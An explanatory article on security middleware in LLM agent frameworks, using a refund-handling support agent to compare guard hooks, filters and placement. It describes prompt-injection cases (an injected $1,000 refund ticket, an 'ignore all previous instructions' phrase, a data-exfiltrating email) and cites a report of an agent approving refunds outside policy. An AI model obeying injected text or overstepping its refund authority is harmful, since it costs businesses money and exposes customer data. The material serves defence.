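# Security middleware for LLM agent frameworks

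## What is security middleware, and why do agents need it?

Security middleware is software inside an AI agent that checks what passes between the language model and the actions the agent can take. A language model only produces text. An agent is a program that turns some of that text into actions. It provides the model with a set of tools, such as a function that looks up an order or sends an email, runs the tools named in the model's output, and gives the model the results. Developers often build on an agent framework, a software library that supplies this program ready-made. LangChain, which makes one of the best-known frameworks, says there are probably hundreds with the same core design.

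Framework developers cannot know what each agent will be used for, so they provide places where application developers can attach their own safeguards. These safeguards may screen text for attacks or abuse, remove personal data, check a proposed action against fixed rules, or hold the action until a person approves it. Practitioners disagree about whether such checks belong in the framework, and some would rather put them in the application's own code or in a separate process.

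### The agent loop

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model, some tools and a set of instructions. The harness is the program around the model that runs the tools and drives a cycle called the agent loop. The loop works on a growing list of messages. The Strands Agents framework sorts these into three types: user messages, which start the loop; assistant messages, which hold the model's output; and tool result messages, which carry results back to the model.

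Take a web shop that uses an agent to answer support tickets. The agent has three tools. `read_ticket` takes a ticket number and returns the customer's message together with the customer's name, addresses and order details. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, and pays the money out. `send_email` takes an address and a text, and sends it. A customer has written in because a $40 lamp arrived broken, and the run goes like this:

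1. The harness assembles the shop's instructions, a description of each tool, and a user message asking the agent to handle ticket 4812. It sends all of this to the model.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request that names a tool and supplies its arguments: here `read_ticket`, with the number 4812. Nothing has happened yet. The tool call is only text in an agreed format.
3. The harness runs `read_ticket` and adds the result to the list of messages.
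4. The harness calls the model again with the longer list. The model now proposes `issue_refund` for $40. The harness runs it, the money leaves the shop's account, and a confirmation joins the list.
5. On the next call the model proposes `send_email` with an apology. The harness sends the email.
6. On the last call the model replies in plain text, with no tool call, that it has settled the ticket. The loop ends.

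That makes four model calls and three tool calls. A harder task can take dozens, and developers usually cap the number of rounds.

On every call, the model receives the whole conversation so far, including all earlier tool results, as *The agent loop* explains for GitHub's command-line coding agent. The customer's words are therefore still in the model's input when it decides on a refund. The loop also runs on its own. In Anthropic's software development kit (SDK) for building agents, the harness executes tools and feeds the results back to the model without returning control to the developer's program in between. Apart from the tools, none of the shop's own code runs between the ticket's arrival and the refund unless someone has deliberately added it.

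### Three kinds of harm

Suppose the ticket about the lamp also says that the shop has already approved a $1,000 goodwill payment and that the support system should issue it before replying. If the model obeys, the shop is the victim of a prompt injection, which is text in a message, document or tool result that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. OpenAI's guide gives a blunter example in its chapter on safeguards, in which a user tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and start a $1,000 refund.

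The weakness lies in how models read text. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the model reads one context, in which the legitimate request and the attacker's text are the same kind of tokens (the small units into which a model's input is split). The developer can ask the model to treat tickets only as information, and a well-trained model mostly will, but nothing in the software enforces this.

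Attackers' messages have also become more convincing. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), models now resist crude commands fairly well, and the attacks that still work resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. OpenAI reproduces one such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025. It looks like a routine follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring, with a few action items, but mentions in passing that the reader's assistant tool has full authorization to fetch an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack succeeded in half of the tests.

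That figure describes one attack, which the researchers reported because it worked, so it is not the general success rate. OpenAI adds that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. But a shop that lets anyone open a ticket gives an attacker unlimited attempts. The UT Austin slides cite a real case, EchoLeak, in which a single email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak files. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's view that some attack methods against AI browsers are likely to persist.

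OpenAI analyses such attacks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both. In the shop, `read_ticket` is the source, and `issue_refund` and `send_email` are the sinks. If the agent had neither sink, an injected ticket could produce a silly answer but could not move money or data.

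An agent can leak customer data without an attacker. Suppose a customer mentions that ticket 4790 concerns the same parcel, but the ticket belongs to a neighbour. The agent might read it and quote the neighbour's address in its reply. Less visibly, each model call may send names and addresses to the company that hosts the model, and copies tend to end up in the shop's logs. LangChain lists cleaning customer service agents' logs as a typical use for its component that detects personal data.

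The remaining harm is the ordinary but expensive mistake, such as when the model reads 40.00 as 4000, or pays the same refund twice because the payment system was slow to confirm the first. There is little public evidence on how often this happens. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* retells a CNBC report about a customer service agent that began approving refunds outside company policy after one such refund had earned a good review, and continued for weeks before anyone noticed. This account is second-hand, so it should be treated only as an illustration. OpenAI lists large refunds among the actions that should have human oversight until people have some confidence in the agent.

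Shops faced all three problems long before they had AI. OpenAI points out that a company gives its human support staff rules, expects some customers to lie to them anyway, and uses payment software to limit how much they can refund. The limit applies even if no one spots the lie. Many safeguards in agent frameworks are meant to limit a model's actions in the same way.

### Hooks, middleware and guards

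A hook is a fixed point in the agent loop where the framework runs code that the developer supplies. Anthropic's SDK includes hooks that fire before a tool runs, after it returns and when the agent finishes. If the code that runs before a tool call rejects it, the tool does not run, and the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. The model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

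In the shop, a developer could use that hook to reject any refund above $100, which would block the injected request for $1,000. But the model receiving the rejection still has the malicious ticket in its context, and "another approach" might be ten refunds of $100. A better rule would also limit the running total of refunds.

Middleware is a reusable component that attaches to one or more hooks and can read, change or stop what passes through. Microsoft's *Agent Middleware* describes it as a way to add logging, security validation or error handling without changing the core logic of the agent or its tools. Much middleware has nothing to do with security. LangChain's *Middleware overview* also mentions retries, analytics and prompt transformation. A guard is any middleware component or check whose purpose is security. Vendors more often say "guardrail", which some also use for the written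 instructions to the model.

Guards use two kinds of checks. A rule-based check applies explicit logic, such as a list of forbidden words, a text pattern that matches credit card numbers, or a limit on an amount. A model-based check uses a language model or a smaller trained classifier to judge the text. According to LangChain, rules are fast, predictable and cheap but may miss nuanced violations, while models catch subtler problems but are slower and cost more.

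A toy guard in Microsoft's documentation shows the weakness of rules. It blocks a request if the latest message contains the word "password" or "secret". In the shop, it would turn away a customer who has forgotten a password and let through one who asks for somebody else's login code. It would also miss the injected ticket, whatever the wording, because it inspects only the message that starts the run, and the ticket arrives later as a tool result.

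A rule can check perfectly, and with almost no computation, whether $1,000 exceeds a $100 limit. Model-based checks are more useful for free text, but the task is hard. OpenAI observes that recognising a well-written injection amounts to recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it. It adds that systems that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless do not usually catch fully developed attacks. In its practical guide, OpenAI therefore recommends using several specialised guards together, because a single one is unlikely to provide enough protection. It also recommends combining guards with ordinary access controls and authentication, which developers can easily forget when a framework lets them add a guard in one line of code.

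### Older ideas behind the design

Agent frameworks took the word "middleware", and much of the design, from web servers. *PEP 3333* (Eby, 2010), the standard for connecting web servers to Python applications, described middleware as a component that acts as an application to the server and as a server to the application. Since the application inside may be another such component, developers can stack them. Django's *Middleware*, part of the manual for a popular Python web framework, defines the term as "a framework of hooks" into the handling of requests and compares the layers to an onion. A request travels inward through each layer and the response travels back out. If an outer layer answers by itself, the request never reaches the inner layers.

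Eby also noted that middleware is generally transparent to both sides, so neither needs special support for it. This is convenient because the shop can add a refund check without changing the refund tool. The drawback is that if a developer forgets to register the check, or registers it on one agent but not another, the tool works exactly as before and no error appears.

Security engineers had thought about this problem decades earlier. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, traced the concept to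 work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning. Any real implementation had to meet three requirements:

- It must always be invoked. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and people must then verify that program just as carefully.
- It must be tamperproof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

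Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had already broken into it repeatedly.

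Anderson also wrote in the report that unless designers build security into a system from the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Taken literally, this condemns most agent middleware, which is sold as something developers can add to an existing agent. But Anderson's hardest case was a hostile user who could write and run arbitrary programs. He thought a secure query system, where users could only query a database, was feasible even on the machines of 1972, provided that the check was part of its design and users had no other facilities. The shop's agent, with its three fixed tools, resembles the query system, while an agent that can write and execute code is much closer to Anderson's hardest case.

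In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned the first of these requirements into a design principle called complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Their list also included simplicity of design and least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its job demands. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege had become a staple of practice while complete mediation and simplicity "have failed to thrive". These two principles correspond to "always invoked" and "small enough to verify", so agent developers have no strong tradition of meeting those requirements to draw on.

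The $100 refund check meets Anderson's standard reasonably well. It is a few lines long, so anyone can verify it. Text in a ticket cannot change it, because hooks in Anthropic's SDK run in the application's process, outside the model's context. An agent with permission to edit files on the same machine might be able to change it, though. The check is always invoked only if the agent has no other route to the payment system, which nobody can determine from the check's code alone. A model-based guard is harder to verify. Anderson considered a few hundred thousand instructions too many to test completely, and a language model has millions or billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as a set of rules.

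## At which points can a guard be attached?

Where the $100 refund limit runs in the agent loop determines what it can read and what it can still prevent. In late 2026, broadly the same positions are available under different names in the main frameworks, which are LangChain, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK).

### One refund, from start to finish

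The run on ticket 4812, which contains the injected claim that the shop has approved a $1,000 goodwill payment, begins with a message asking the agent to handle the ticket. LangChain's *Custom middleware* calls the hook at this point `before_agent`, and it fires once per run. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes the OpenAI SDK's equivalent, input guardrails, which receive the same input as the agent. Google's *Plugins* lists two hooks that fire before any agent starts: `on_user_message_callback`, which can replace the user's message, and `before_run_callback`, which can end the run with a prepared answer. A guard at the start can turn away a customer who is not logged in or who has opened fifty tickets that morning, but it can't catch the injection because the agent has not yet read the ticket.

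The next position is before each of the four model calls in this run. A guard here can read the whole list of messages. On the first call, the list holds only the request, but on the second it also holds the ticket, with the customer's addresses and the injected sentence. Microsoft notes that its chat middleware, which intercepts requests to the model, also runs on the calls that send tool results back. OpenAI's counterpart, the function `call_model_input_filter`, can edit the fully prepared input just before the call, and OpenAI's *Running agents* suggests using it to redact sensitive data or trim a long history. Such an edit may affect only one call. When a LangChain guard passes an altered copy of the request to the model, the stored conversation keeps the original text, so the guard must repeat the edit on the next round.

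After each model call, a guard can inspect the model's reply before the harness acts on it. This is the first point where the proposed `issue_refund` for $1,000 is visible. It is also the best place to catch calls that are harmless individually but harmful together. A model can propose several tool calls in one reply, so a guard here can inspect ten $100 refunds together, whereas a guard on the individual tool call receives them one by one. LangChain's hook is `after_model`, and Google's is `after_model_callback`, which can replace the reply.

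All five frameworks let a guard refuse a tool call just before the tool runs. The guard receives the tool's name and arguments, which suits a rule about amounts because the $1,000 is now a labelled value rather than a phrase in a customer's message. Microsoft's framework validates the arguments before passing them to the guard. In OpenAI's sample code, the guard has to parse them from a string, so a careful developer also decides what happens if the string is malformed.

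A guard can also check the result after the tool has run. For `read_ticket`, this is the earliest point to inspect the injected sentence. Anthropic's `PostToolUse` hook can append a note to the result or replace it before the model receives it. OpenAI's tool guardrails can replace the output with a rejection message. For `issue_refund`, a guard at this point offers little protection because it can only rewrite the confirmation after the money has been sent.

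At the end of the run, OpenAI's output guardrails check the final answer and can stop the application from receiving it. Google's `after_agent_callback` can't withhold the answer in this way. Google's *Callbacks* warns that content returned there is added after the agent's output and does not replace it, so a guard that finds a neighbour's address in the answer cannot remove it at that point. Google recommends `after_model_callback` for changing a reply. In the shop, a privacy check on the final answer would miss the text that the customer reads, because that text went out earlier as an argument of `send_email` and the agent's last message says only that it has settled the ticket.

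The table lists the hooks by position.

| Position | LangChain | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Agent SDK | Google ADK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of run | `before_agent` | agent middleware | input guardrail | `UserPromptSubmit` | `on_user_message_callback`, `before_run_callback`, `before_agent_callback` |
| Before each model call | `before_model`, `wrap_model_call` | chat middleware | `call_model_input_filter` (edits only) | – | `before_model_callback` |
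| After each model call | `after_model`, `wrap_model_call` | chat middleware | `on_llm_end` (observes only) | – | `after_model_callback` |
| Before each tool call | `wrap_tool_call` | function middleware | tool input guardrail | `PreToolUse` | `before_tool_callback` |
| After each tool call | `wrap_tool_call` | function middleware | tool output guardrail | `PostToolUse` | `after_tool_callback` |
| End of run | `after_agent` | agent middleware | output guardrail | `Stop` | `after_agent_callback`, `after_run_callback` (cleanup only) |

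The dashes mean that Anthropic's guide to the SDK's hooks describes no event around a single model call. In that SDK, a developer who wants to clean the ticket before the model reads it would use `PostToolUse`. Some entries also depend on the kind of tool, since several frameworks exempt certain built-in tools from their hooks.

### Watching, changing and stopping

Some hooks only let the developer watch what the agent does. OpenAI's *Lifecycle* lists methods that run when an agent, a model call or a tool starts and ends, all of which return nothing. One of them, `on_tool_start`, runs immediately before the tool and usually exposes its name and arguments. A developer who put the refund limit there could log the $1,000 refund, but would have no return value with which to refuse it. In Anthropic's SDK, a hook that only writes logs or sends notifications can tell the agent to continue without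 waiting, after which the hook cannot block or change anything.

A more powerful guard can rewrite what passes through it. Before a tool runs, Anthropic's `PreToolUse` hook can return an `updatedInput` that replaces the tool's arguments. Anthropic's example redirects a file write to a sandbox directory, a confined area where the file can do little damage. `updatedInput` replaces the entire input, so the guard must copy over any fields that should stay the same.

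Refusing a call is safer than rewriting it when the value is an amount of money. If a guard quietly changed the refund from $1,000 to $100, the customer would still receive money they had no claim to. The model asked for $1,000, so unless the tool's confirmation clearly states the amount, the apology email may promise money that the shop never sent. Rewriting works better where the original value has no meaning to anyone else, as with the location of a temporary file.

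Anthropic's hook refuses a tool call by returning the decision "deny" with a reason for the model. OpenAI's tool guardrails return `rejectContent` with a message. In Google's ADK, the guard returns a dictionary, and the framework skips the tool and passes the dictionary to the model as the tool's result. The wording of a refusal matters most in ADK, because the model receives it in the same form as a genuine result. If a guard blocked a payment but returned only a status of "done", the model would tell the customer that the payment had gone through.

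Aborting the run is more drastic. OpenAI calls its mechanism a tripwire. When the guard reports a violation, the SDK throws an error and execution halts. The application must catch the error and decide what to do with the ticket. In the Python version of Microsoft's framework, a guard raises an exception called `MiddlewareTermination`, which skips the rest of the chain and can carry a custom response. The C# version has a `Terminate` flag for tool calls, but Microsoft warns that it can leave a tool call in the conversation history without a matching result, which may make that history unusable for later runs. Aborting does not undo the effects of tools that have already run. If the agent issued the refund in round two and a guard aborts in round three, the refund still stands, but the customer gets no email.

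A guard can also pause a tool call instead of allowing or refusing it. In the OpenAI SDK, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run then stops before the tool executes and returns a list of pending approvals and a saved state from which the application can resume. Anthropic's `PreToolUse` hook can return "ask", which requests permission, or "defer", which ends the turn so that the application can resume the call later.

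A LangChain guard can also redirect the run by returning `jump_to` with one of three targets: the model, the tools, or the end of the run. For example, if an `after_model` guard finds the neighbour's address in a draft reply, it can add a message explaining the problem and send the run back to the model to try again. The developer has to declare the permitted targets in advance and should also limit the number of retries, because a model that keeps repeating the address could otherwise loop indefinitely. A jump to the end goes to the first `after_agent` hook, if there is one, so guards at the end of the run still run.

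### How a wrap-style hook works

LangChain distinguishes node-style hooks, which run at one point and return, from wrap-style hooks, which surround a model call or a tool call. A wrap-style guard receives two things: the request, and a function called the handler that carries the request out. The guard itself decides when to call the handler. In LangChain, the refund limit could look like this:

```python
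@wrap_tool_call
def limit_refund(request, handler):
    call = request.tool_call
    if call["name"] == "issue_refund" and call["args"]["amount"] > 100:
        return ToolMessage("Refused: this refund needs a supervisor.",
                           tool_call_id=call["id"])
    return handler(request)
```

For the injected $1,000 refund, the function short-circuits by returning a refusal without calling the handler, so the refund tool never runs. For the $40 refund for the broken lamp, it calls the handler once and passes on the result. The function also runs for `read_ticket` and `send_email`, but lets both through because their names do not match the refund tool's.

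A guard may also call the handler several times. LangChain's own example is a retry: if a model call fails, the code tries again, up to three times in all. Applied to tools, it would look like this:

```python
@wrap_tool_call
def retry_tool(request, handler):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return handler(request)
        except TimeoutError:
            if attempt == 2:
                raise
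```

Retrying `read_ticket` is harmless, but retrying `issue_refund` could pay a customer three times, because a timeout does not prove that the payment failed. A developer could limit retries to tools that only read data, or give each refund a unique key so that the payment system ignores repeats.

All three kinds of Microsoft middleware are wrap-style. In the Python version, the handler is called `call_next` and takes no arguments. The guard changes a shared context object, which holds the messages or the tool's arguments, and then calls `call_next()`. If the guard returns without calling `call_next()`, the step does not happen.

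Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mostly provide separate functions that run before and after a call. Both styles can enforce the same refund limit, and the separate functions are easier to read. The wrap style helps when a check needs both the request and the result, such as comparing the amount requested with the amount the payment system confirms. The guard can keep the requested amount in a local variable until the confirmation arrives. With Anthropic's hooks, the developer has to save that amount in one function and look it up in the other, using the identifier that the SDK assigns to each tool call.

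### Attaching a guard to an agent, a run or a tool

Position in the loop is only half of the choice. The developer also decides which agents, runs and tools the guard applies to.

Attaching a guard to the agent is the common default. In LangChain, the developer passes a list of middleware when creating the agent. Microsoft's *Agent vs Run Scope* describes an equivalent that the developer configures once for every run. Microsoft also accepts middleware for a single run, which suits temporary debugging or a stricter check for customers without an account. The weakness of run-level guards is that every part of the application that starts a run must include them. If the shop's website includes them but its nightly batch job does not, the batch job runs with only the agent's own guards.

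An agent-level guard can also cover less than it seems to when several agents cooperate. Suppose the shop adds a reception agent that sorts tickets and hands refund cases to a specialist. In the OpenAI SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. An input guardrail on the refund specialist would therefore never run for a ticket that came through reception, even though the specialist is the agent with access to money. Developers can also set guardrails for a whole run, but these too check only the initial input and the final output. For such systems, OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

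Google handles the same problem with two kinds of component. A callback belongs to one agent. A plugin is a bundle of callbacks that the developer registers once, on the object that runs the application, and it applies to every agent, model call and tool under that object. Google recommends plugins for security rules. With a plugin, the refund limit would cover the reception agent, the specialist and any agent added later. An agent's own callbacks can also leave gaps. Google's *Types of Callbacks* notes that every type of agent has callbacks that run before and after the agent, but only agents driven by a language model have model and tool callbacks, so agents that merely run other agents in sequence lack them.

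The narrowest place to attach a guard is the tool. OpenAI's tool guardrails are part of the tool's definition, so they run on every invocation, whichever agent makes it. Anthropic achieves a similar result with hooks, which the developer registers with a matcher, a pattern that selects tools by name. Matchers do not check arguments, so the hook itself has to make the comparison with $100. A matcher also has to fit the tool's exact name, and Anthropic lists a mismatch among the common reasons a hook fails to fire. If someone renames `issue_refund` to `refund_order` without updating the matcher, refunds continue without the check.

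The refund limit arguably belongs on the tool, because the danger is in the payment and every agent that can pay has to use the tool. Google also describes a version without a hook, in which the developer writes the restriction into the tool's own code. Checks on conversation, such as whether a customer is abusive or off topic, fit the agent better, because the same words can be acceptable for one agent but not for another.

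### How guards remember

A guard that limits the running total of refunds must keep data, called state, from one call to the next, so its behaviour depends on how long that data lasts.

LangChain lets middleware add its own fields to the agent's state. The shop could add a field for the total refunded so far, read it before each refund and update it afterwards. With a limit of $200 per run, the third refund of $100 would fail. However, if the harness runs several tool calls at the same time, each check may read the old total before any of the others has updated it. Limits like this are easy to get wrong. An example guard in LangChain's documentation counts model calls and ends the run when the count exceeds ten, but it permits eleven calls because it tests the count before each call and increases it afterwards. Retries can also distort a count, because when an outer guard repeats a model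 call, LangChain discards the state updates that inner wrap-style guards returned from the earlier attempts. A budget for model use that relies on those updates would miss what the failed attempts used.

A total that lasts for one run does not stop an attacker who opens ten tickets, because each ticket starts a new run at zero. A sample plugin in Google's documentation keeps its counters on the plugin object, so they continue across runs. This is still a poor fit for refunds, because the counter would mix all customers together, disappear whenever the program restarts, and exist separately on each server. The reliable place for a per-customer limit is the shop's own database. The guard then needs the customer's identity, which should not come from the model. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a context object that the application supplies and the SDK forwards to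 every tool and guardrail. If the application puts the customer number from the login system there, text in a ticket cannot change it.

State that lasts too long can leak data. Microsoft's sample code includes a cache that stores the agent's answers on the middleware object, keyed by the text of the latest message. In the sample, a second run with the same question about the weather gets the stored answer. If the shop used this design in a customer chat and shared one object among all customers, two customers who both typed "Where is my order?" would get the same reply, containing the first customer's delivery details. To prevent this, the key would need to include the customer's identity.

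Guards can also pass information through shared state. Microsoft gives every middleware component in a chain access to a shared dictionary called `metadata`. In the same sample, a security guard sets an entry named `security_validated` to true, and a later component reads it. An ordinary dictionary does not record which component wrote an entry, and any other component in the chain could set the same value. A guard that releases money should repeat the check or read from a source that only trusted code can write to.

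The risk grows when state leaves the program's memory, such as when a paused run is stored in a database until someone approves it. Anyone able to edit the stored record could change a $40 refund to $4,000 before the run resumes. Google's Tool Call Integrity plugin signs each stored tool call with a secret key and runs the tool only if the signature still matches, but it does not check tools that run as steps in Google's workflow system.

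## What can content filters catch, and do they finish in time?

A content filter is a guard that uses rules or a model to classify text as acceptable or not. It can protect an agent only once a developer has decided which text it checks, when it runs, and what happens when it rejects something. Even an accurate filter fails if it never receives the injected ticket, or if it flags the ticket after the agent has issued the refund.

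### From filter to middleware

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit of such filters, which NVIDIA calls rails. Its `GuardrailsMiddleware` class connects them to a LangChain agent. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware*, input rails run at LangChain's `before_model` hook and output rails at `after_model`. Both hooks run on every pass of the agent's loop, so the rails check the input and output of each model call, including calls in the middle of a task. The input and output guardrails in OpenAI's SDK check only the initial input and final output of a run.

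In NVIDIA's sample configuration, each rail sends a question to a language model. For the input rail, the model receives a short company policy and the user's message, and answers yes or no to whether the message should be blocked. If the answer is yes, the middleware skips the agent's model call and jumps to the end of the run. If an output rail blocks a reply, the middleware replaces it with a fixed policy message. The replacement contains no tool calls, so the loop ends and any refund proposed in the blocked reply is not carried out.

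With four model calls, the run on ticket 4812 would get eight rounds of checks, but the rails read only the `content` field of a message. They would check the opening request, the closing statement that the ticket is settled, and any remarks the model makes alongside its tool calls. They would miss the attack, which is the ticket's claim about a $1,000 goodwill payment, because the ticket comes back as a tool result and tool results bypass the input rails. They would also miss the action it causes, because the refund amount and the whole text of the apology email are arguments of tool calls, which LangChain stores in a different field.

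NVIDIA documents both gaps and advises developers to keep the output rails on, so that the final response is still checked if a tool returned something unsafe. This helps when customers read a chatbot's final response, but in the shop, the email has already been sent by then. Output rails can also raise false alarms, because replies that propose a tool call often have empty content, and some model-based rails flag the empty text as a violation. Developers can avoid this by switching the output rails off, but NVIDIA warns that they then lose the check on the final response.

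OpenAI's separate library of ready-made guardrails runs its injection check before and after each tool call, to test whether the tool's action matches what the user wanted. Its filters for personal data and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) run only on the agent's input and output. By default, a violation at a tool blocks only that call or its result, so the agent continues and can explain the problem to the user.

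A filter moved to a new position will not necessarily work well there. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* reports that most guardrail models were trained on the inputs and outputs of agent systems, not on what passes inside them. A filter's accuracy on chat is weak evidence of how well it will judge the output of `read_ticket`, because a customer record full of order codes looks little like a chat message.

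### Evidence on placement

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, tested one filter in many positions. Their system consists of several cooperating models. A planner splits a question into subtasks, three workers answer them with the help of a tool and a shared memory, and a final model writes the answer. The same gate checks text at six kinds of handoff:

- from the user to the planner
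- from the planner to a worker
- from the tool to a worker
- from the memory to a worker
- from a worker to the memory or to a verifier
- from the joined answers to the final model

The gate compares each sentence with a fixed list of 20 attack phrases. A small local model turns every sentence and phrase into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The risk score of a text *t* is

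risk(*t*) = max cos(e(*s*), e(*b*)),

where *s* runs over the sentences of *t*, *b* runs over the attack phrases, and e gives the vector. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Because the score is the maximum, a single bad sentence cannot hide in a long harmless document. At 0.60 or above, the gate blocks the text. Between 0.42 and 0.60 it keeps only the first two sentences, and below that it lets everything through. One check takes about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

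An attack succeeded if it made the system print a harmless marker in the final answer. Each figure below comes from 30 questions.

| Attack success, without → with the gates | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection in the user's prompt | 80% → 3% | 77% → 10% | 33% → 17% |
| Reworded injection | 63% → 60% | 57% → 57% | 67% → 67% |
| Injection in a tool result | 7% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

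The gate at the entrance provided nearly all the protection against direct injection. With only that gate removed, attacks on the two small open models again succeeded 73% and 77% of the time. Removing any other single gate changed nothing on those models. The drop in attack success for GPT-5 was too small to be statistically significant, and GPT-5 also ran behind a content filter from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

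In the tool-result tests, the tool gate blocked all 30 attacks on each of five models (the three above and two of Anthropic's), or 150 in total. Without any gates, only two of those 150 attacks succeeded, both on Qwen. The experiment shows that the gate blocks these attacks as intended, but it gives little evidence of how much harm a gate in that position prevents, because the models resisted nearly all of them anyway.

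Hossain and colleagues also traced what stopped each attack. With GPT-5 and no gates, Azure's filter stopped 54 of 90 tool and memory attacks, and the model stopped the other 36. They call this "borrowed safety" because the application depends on it but doesn't control it. A company that switched providers might lose a filter it didn't know it had, even if its own code stayed the same.

Early blocking also saves time. An attack blocked at the entrance triggers no model calls, so runs with direct injections finished 4.31 times as fast on Qwen and 3.05 times as fast on Llama. Legitimate requests don't get this speedup, because they pass through all the gates and then through the verifier, which scores each worker's output five times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's statement that the defence needs no additional model calls is therefore true only of the gates.

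The result on reworded attacks is poor. A filter that asked a language model to judge the input did much better, with no attacks succeeding on Qwen or Llama and 43% succeeding on GPT-5, but it checked only the user's prompt. Attackers can evade content filters in general by adapting their inputs to them. The gate's middle option also performed badly at the entrance, where only 41% to 77% of the shortened prompts were safe, depending on the model. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the entrance gate should perhaps only block, though they did not test this.

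The results are noisy because each sample has only 30 cases. GPT-5 with all the gates on shows 17% success in the main comparison and 7% in the experiment that removes gates one at a time. The drops on Qwen and Llama are much larger than this 10-point gap, but small differences mean very little.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Oracle that attaches three different checkers to an agent's execution hooks. One looks for injected instructions in the user's messages, another looks for them in tool results, and the third judges whether the user's request supports an action that changes something. Each checker is a prompt to Gemma-4-26B, a model separate from the one that runs the agent. In the shop, the tool-result checker would read the ticket, and the action checker would assess whether "handle ticket 4812" justifies a payment of $1,000.

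Applications with several agents have a further layer, in which the developer writes a charter for each agent describing its role, its capabilities and the messages it may exchange. Fixed rules check message routes, formats and capabilities, and a model checks whether a message's content fits the charter.

Across six test collections, guarding an agent running on GPT-5.6-Terra cut attack success from 27.1% to 4.8%. The relative reduction ranged from 71.5% to 86.3% across the three agent models tested. Performance on ordinary tasks did not fall below the unguarded agents' margin of error. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the hook checkers alone lowered attack success to 7.8%, and the model-based charter checks lowered it further, to 5.1%. The fixed rules alone lowered it only to 26.4%, although they covered routes and formats, not things like refund amounts.

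Results vary widely around these averages. On ACIArena, where malicious instructions spread from one agent to another, the hook checkers alone lowered the attack success rate from 24.0% to 23.8%. Adding the model-based charter checks lowered it to 12.0%. A message between two agents can look harmless to a checker that has no information about what either agent is supposed to do.

The overall figure also depends heavily on one type of attack. Just over a third of the attacks come from OverThink, which uses decoys to make a model spend computation on pointless reasoning. MAS-Guard reduced their success rate from 34.5% to 0.0%, which accounts for more than half of the total improvement. Agent Security Bench matters more to the shop because it counts an attack as successful when a malicious tool runs. On that benchmark, the success rate fell from 44.6% to 13.2%, so about one attack in eight still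 ran a malicious tool.

### Blocking and parallel guards

A check that calls a model can take as long as a step of the agent. A blocking guard finishes before the step it checks begins, so it adds its whole running time to the user's wait. A parallel guard runs at the same time as the step and often adds no time.

Input guardrails in the OpenAI Agents SDK run in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a guardrail trips. After developers reported this problem, OpenAI added a `run_in_parallel` option to the Python version in October 2025. Setting it to false makes the guardrail finish before the agent starts. The option is named `runInParallel` in the JavaScript version.

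Suppose the shop also runs a live chat where logged-in customers can request refunds. Someone posing as the shop's management types a message demanding $1,000. The guard runs alongside the agent and takes 900 milliseconds to recognise the trick. The agent's model takes 600 milliseconds to propose `issue_refund` and the payment takes another 200, so the money is sent before the guard finishes. These numbers are made up, but similar ones can easily occur when the guard and the agent call separate models at the same time.

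| Time | Parallel guard | Blocking guard | Guard runs beside the model, tools wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Guard and model start | Guard starts | Guard and model start |
| 600 ms | Refund tool starts | Guard still running | Model proposes the refund, tool waits |
| 800 ms | Payment goes through | Guard still running | Tool still waiting |
| 900 ms | Guard trips after the payment | Guard trips, model never starts | Guard trips, refund never starts |
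| Start of refund for an honest customer | 600 ms | 1,500 ms | 900 ms |

The last column shows a compromise that developers can build from existing parts. The check starts together with the model call, and a guard on the refund tool holds the payment until the verdict arrives. If the check rejects the request, the model call may have wasted some tokens, but no refund is paid. An honest customer waits 300 milliseconds longer than with the parallel guard, instead of 900 milliseconds longer.

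A parallel guard protects a tool only if the guard finishes before the tool starts, and a fast average time does not guarantee that. A guard that usually takes 300 milliseconds but takes 900 once in a hundred times will sometimes finish too late, and an attacker with unlimited attempts needs that to happen only once. The error that the SDK throws also does not show whether the refund went out, so the application's error handler should check the payment records before reporting that the guard stopped the attack.

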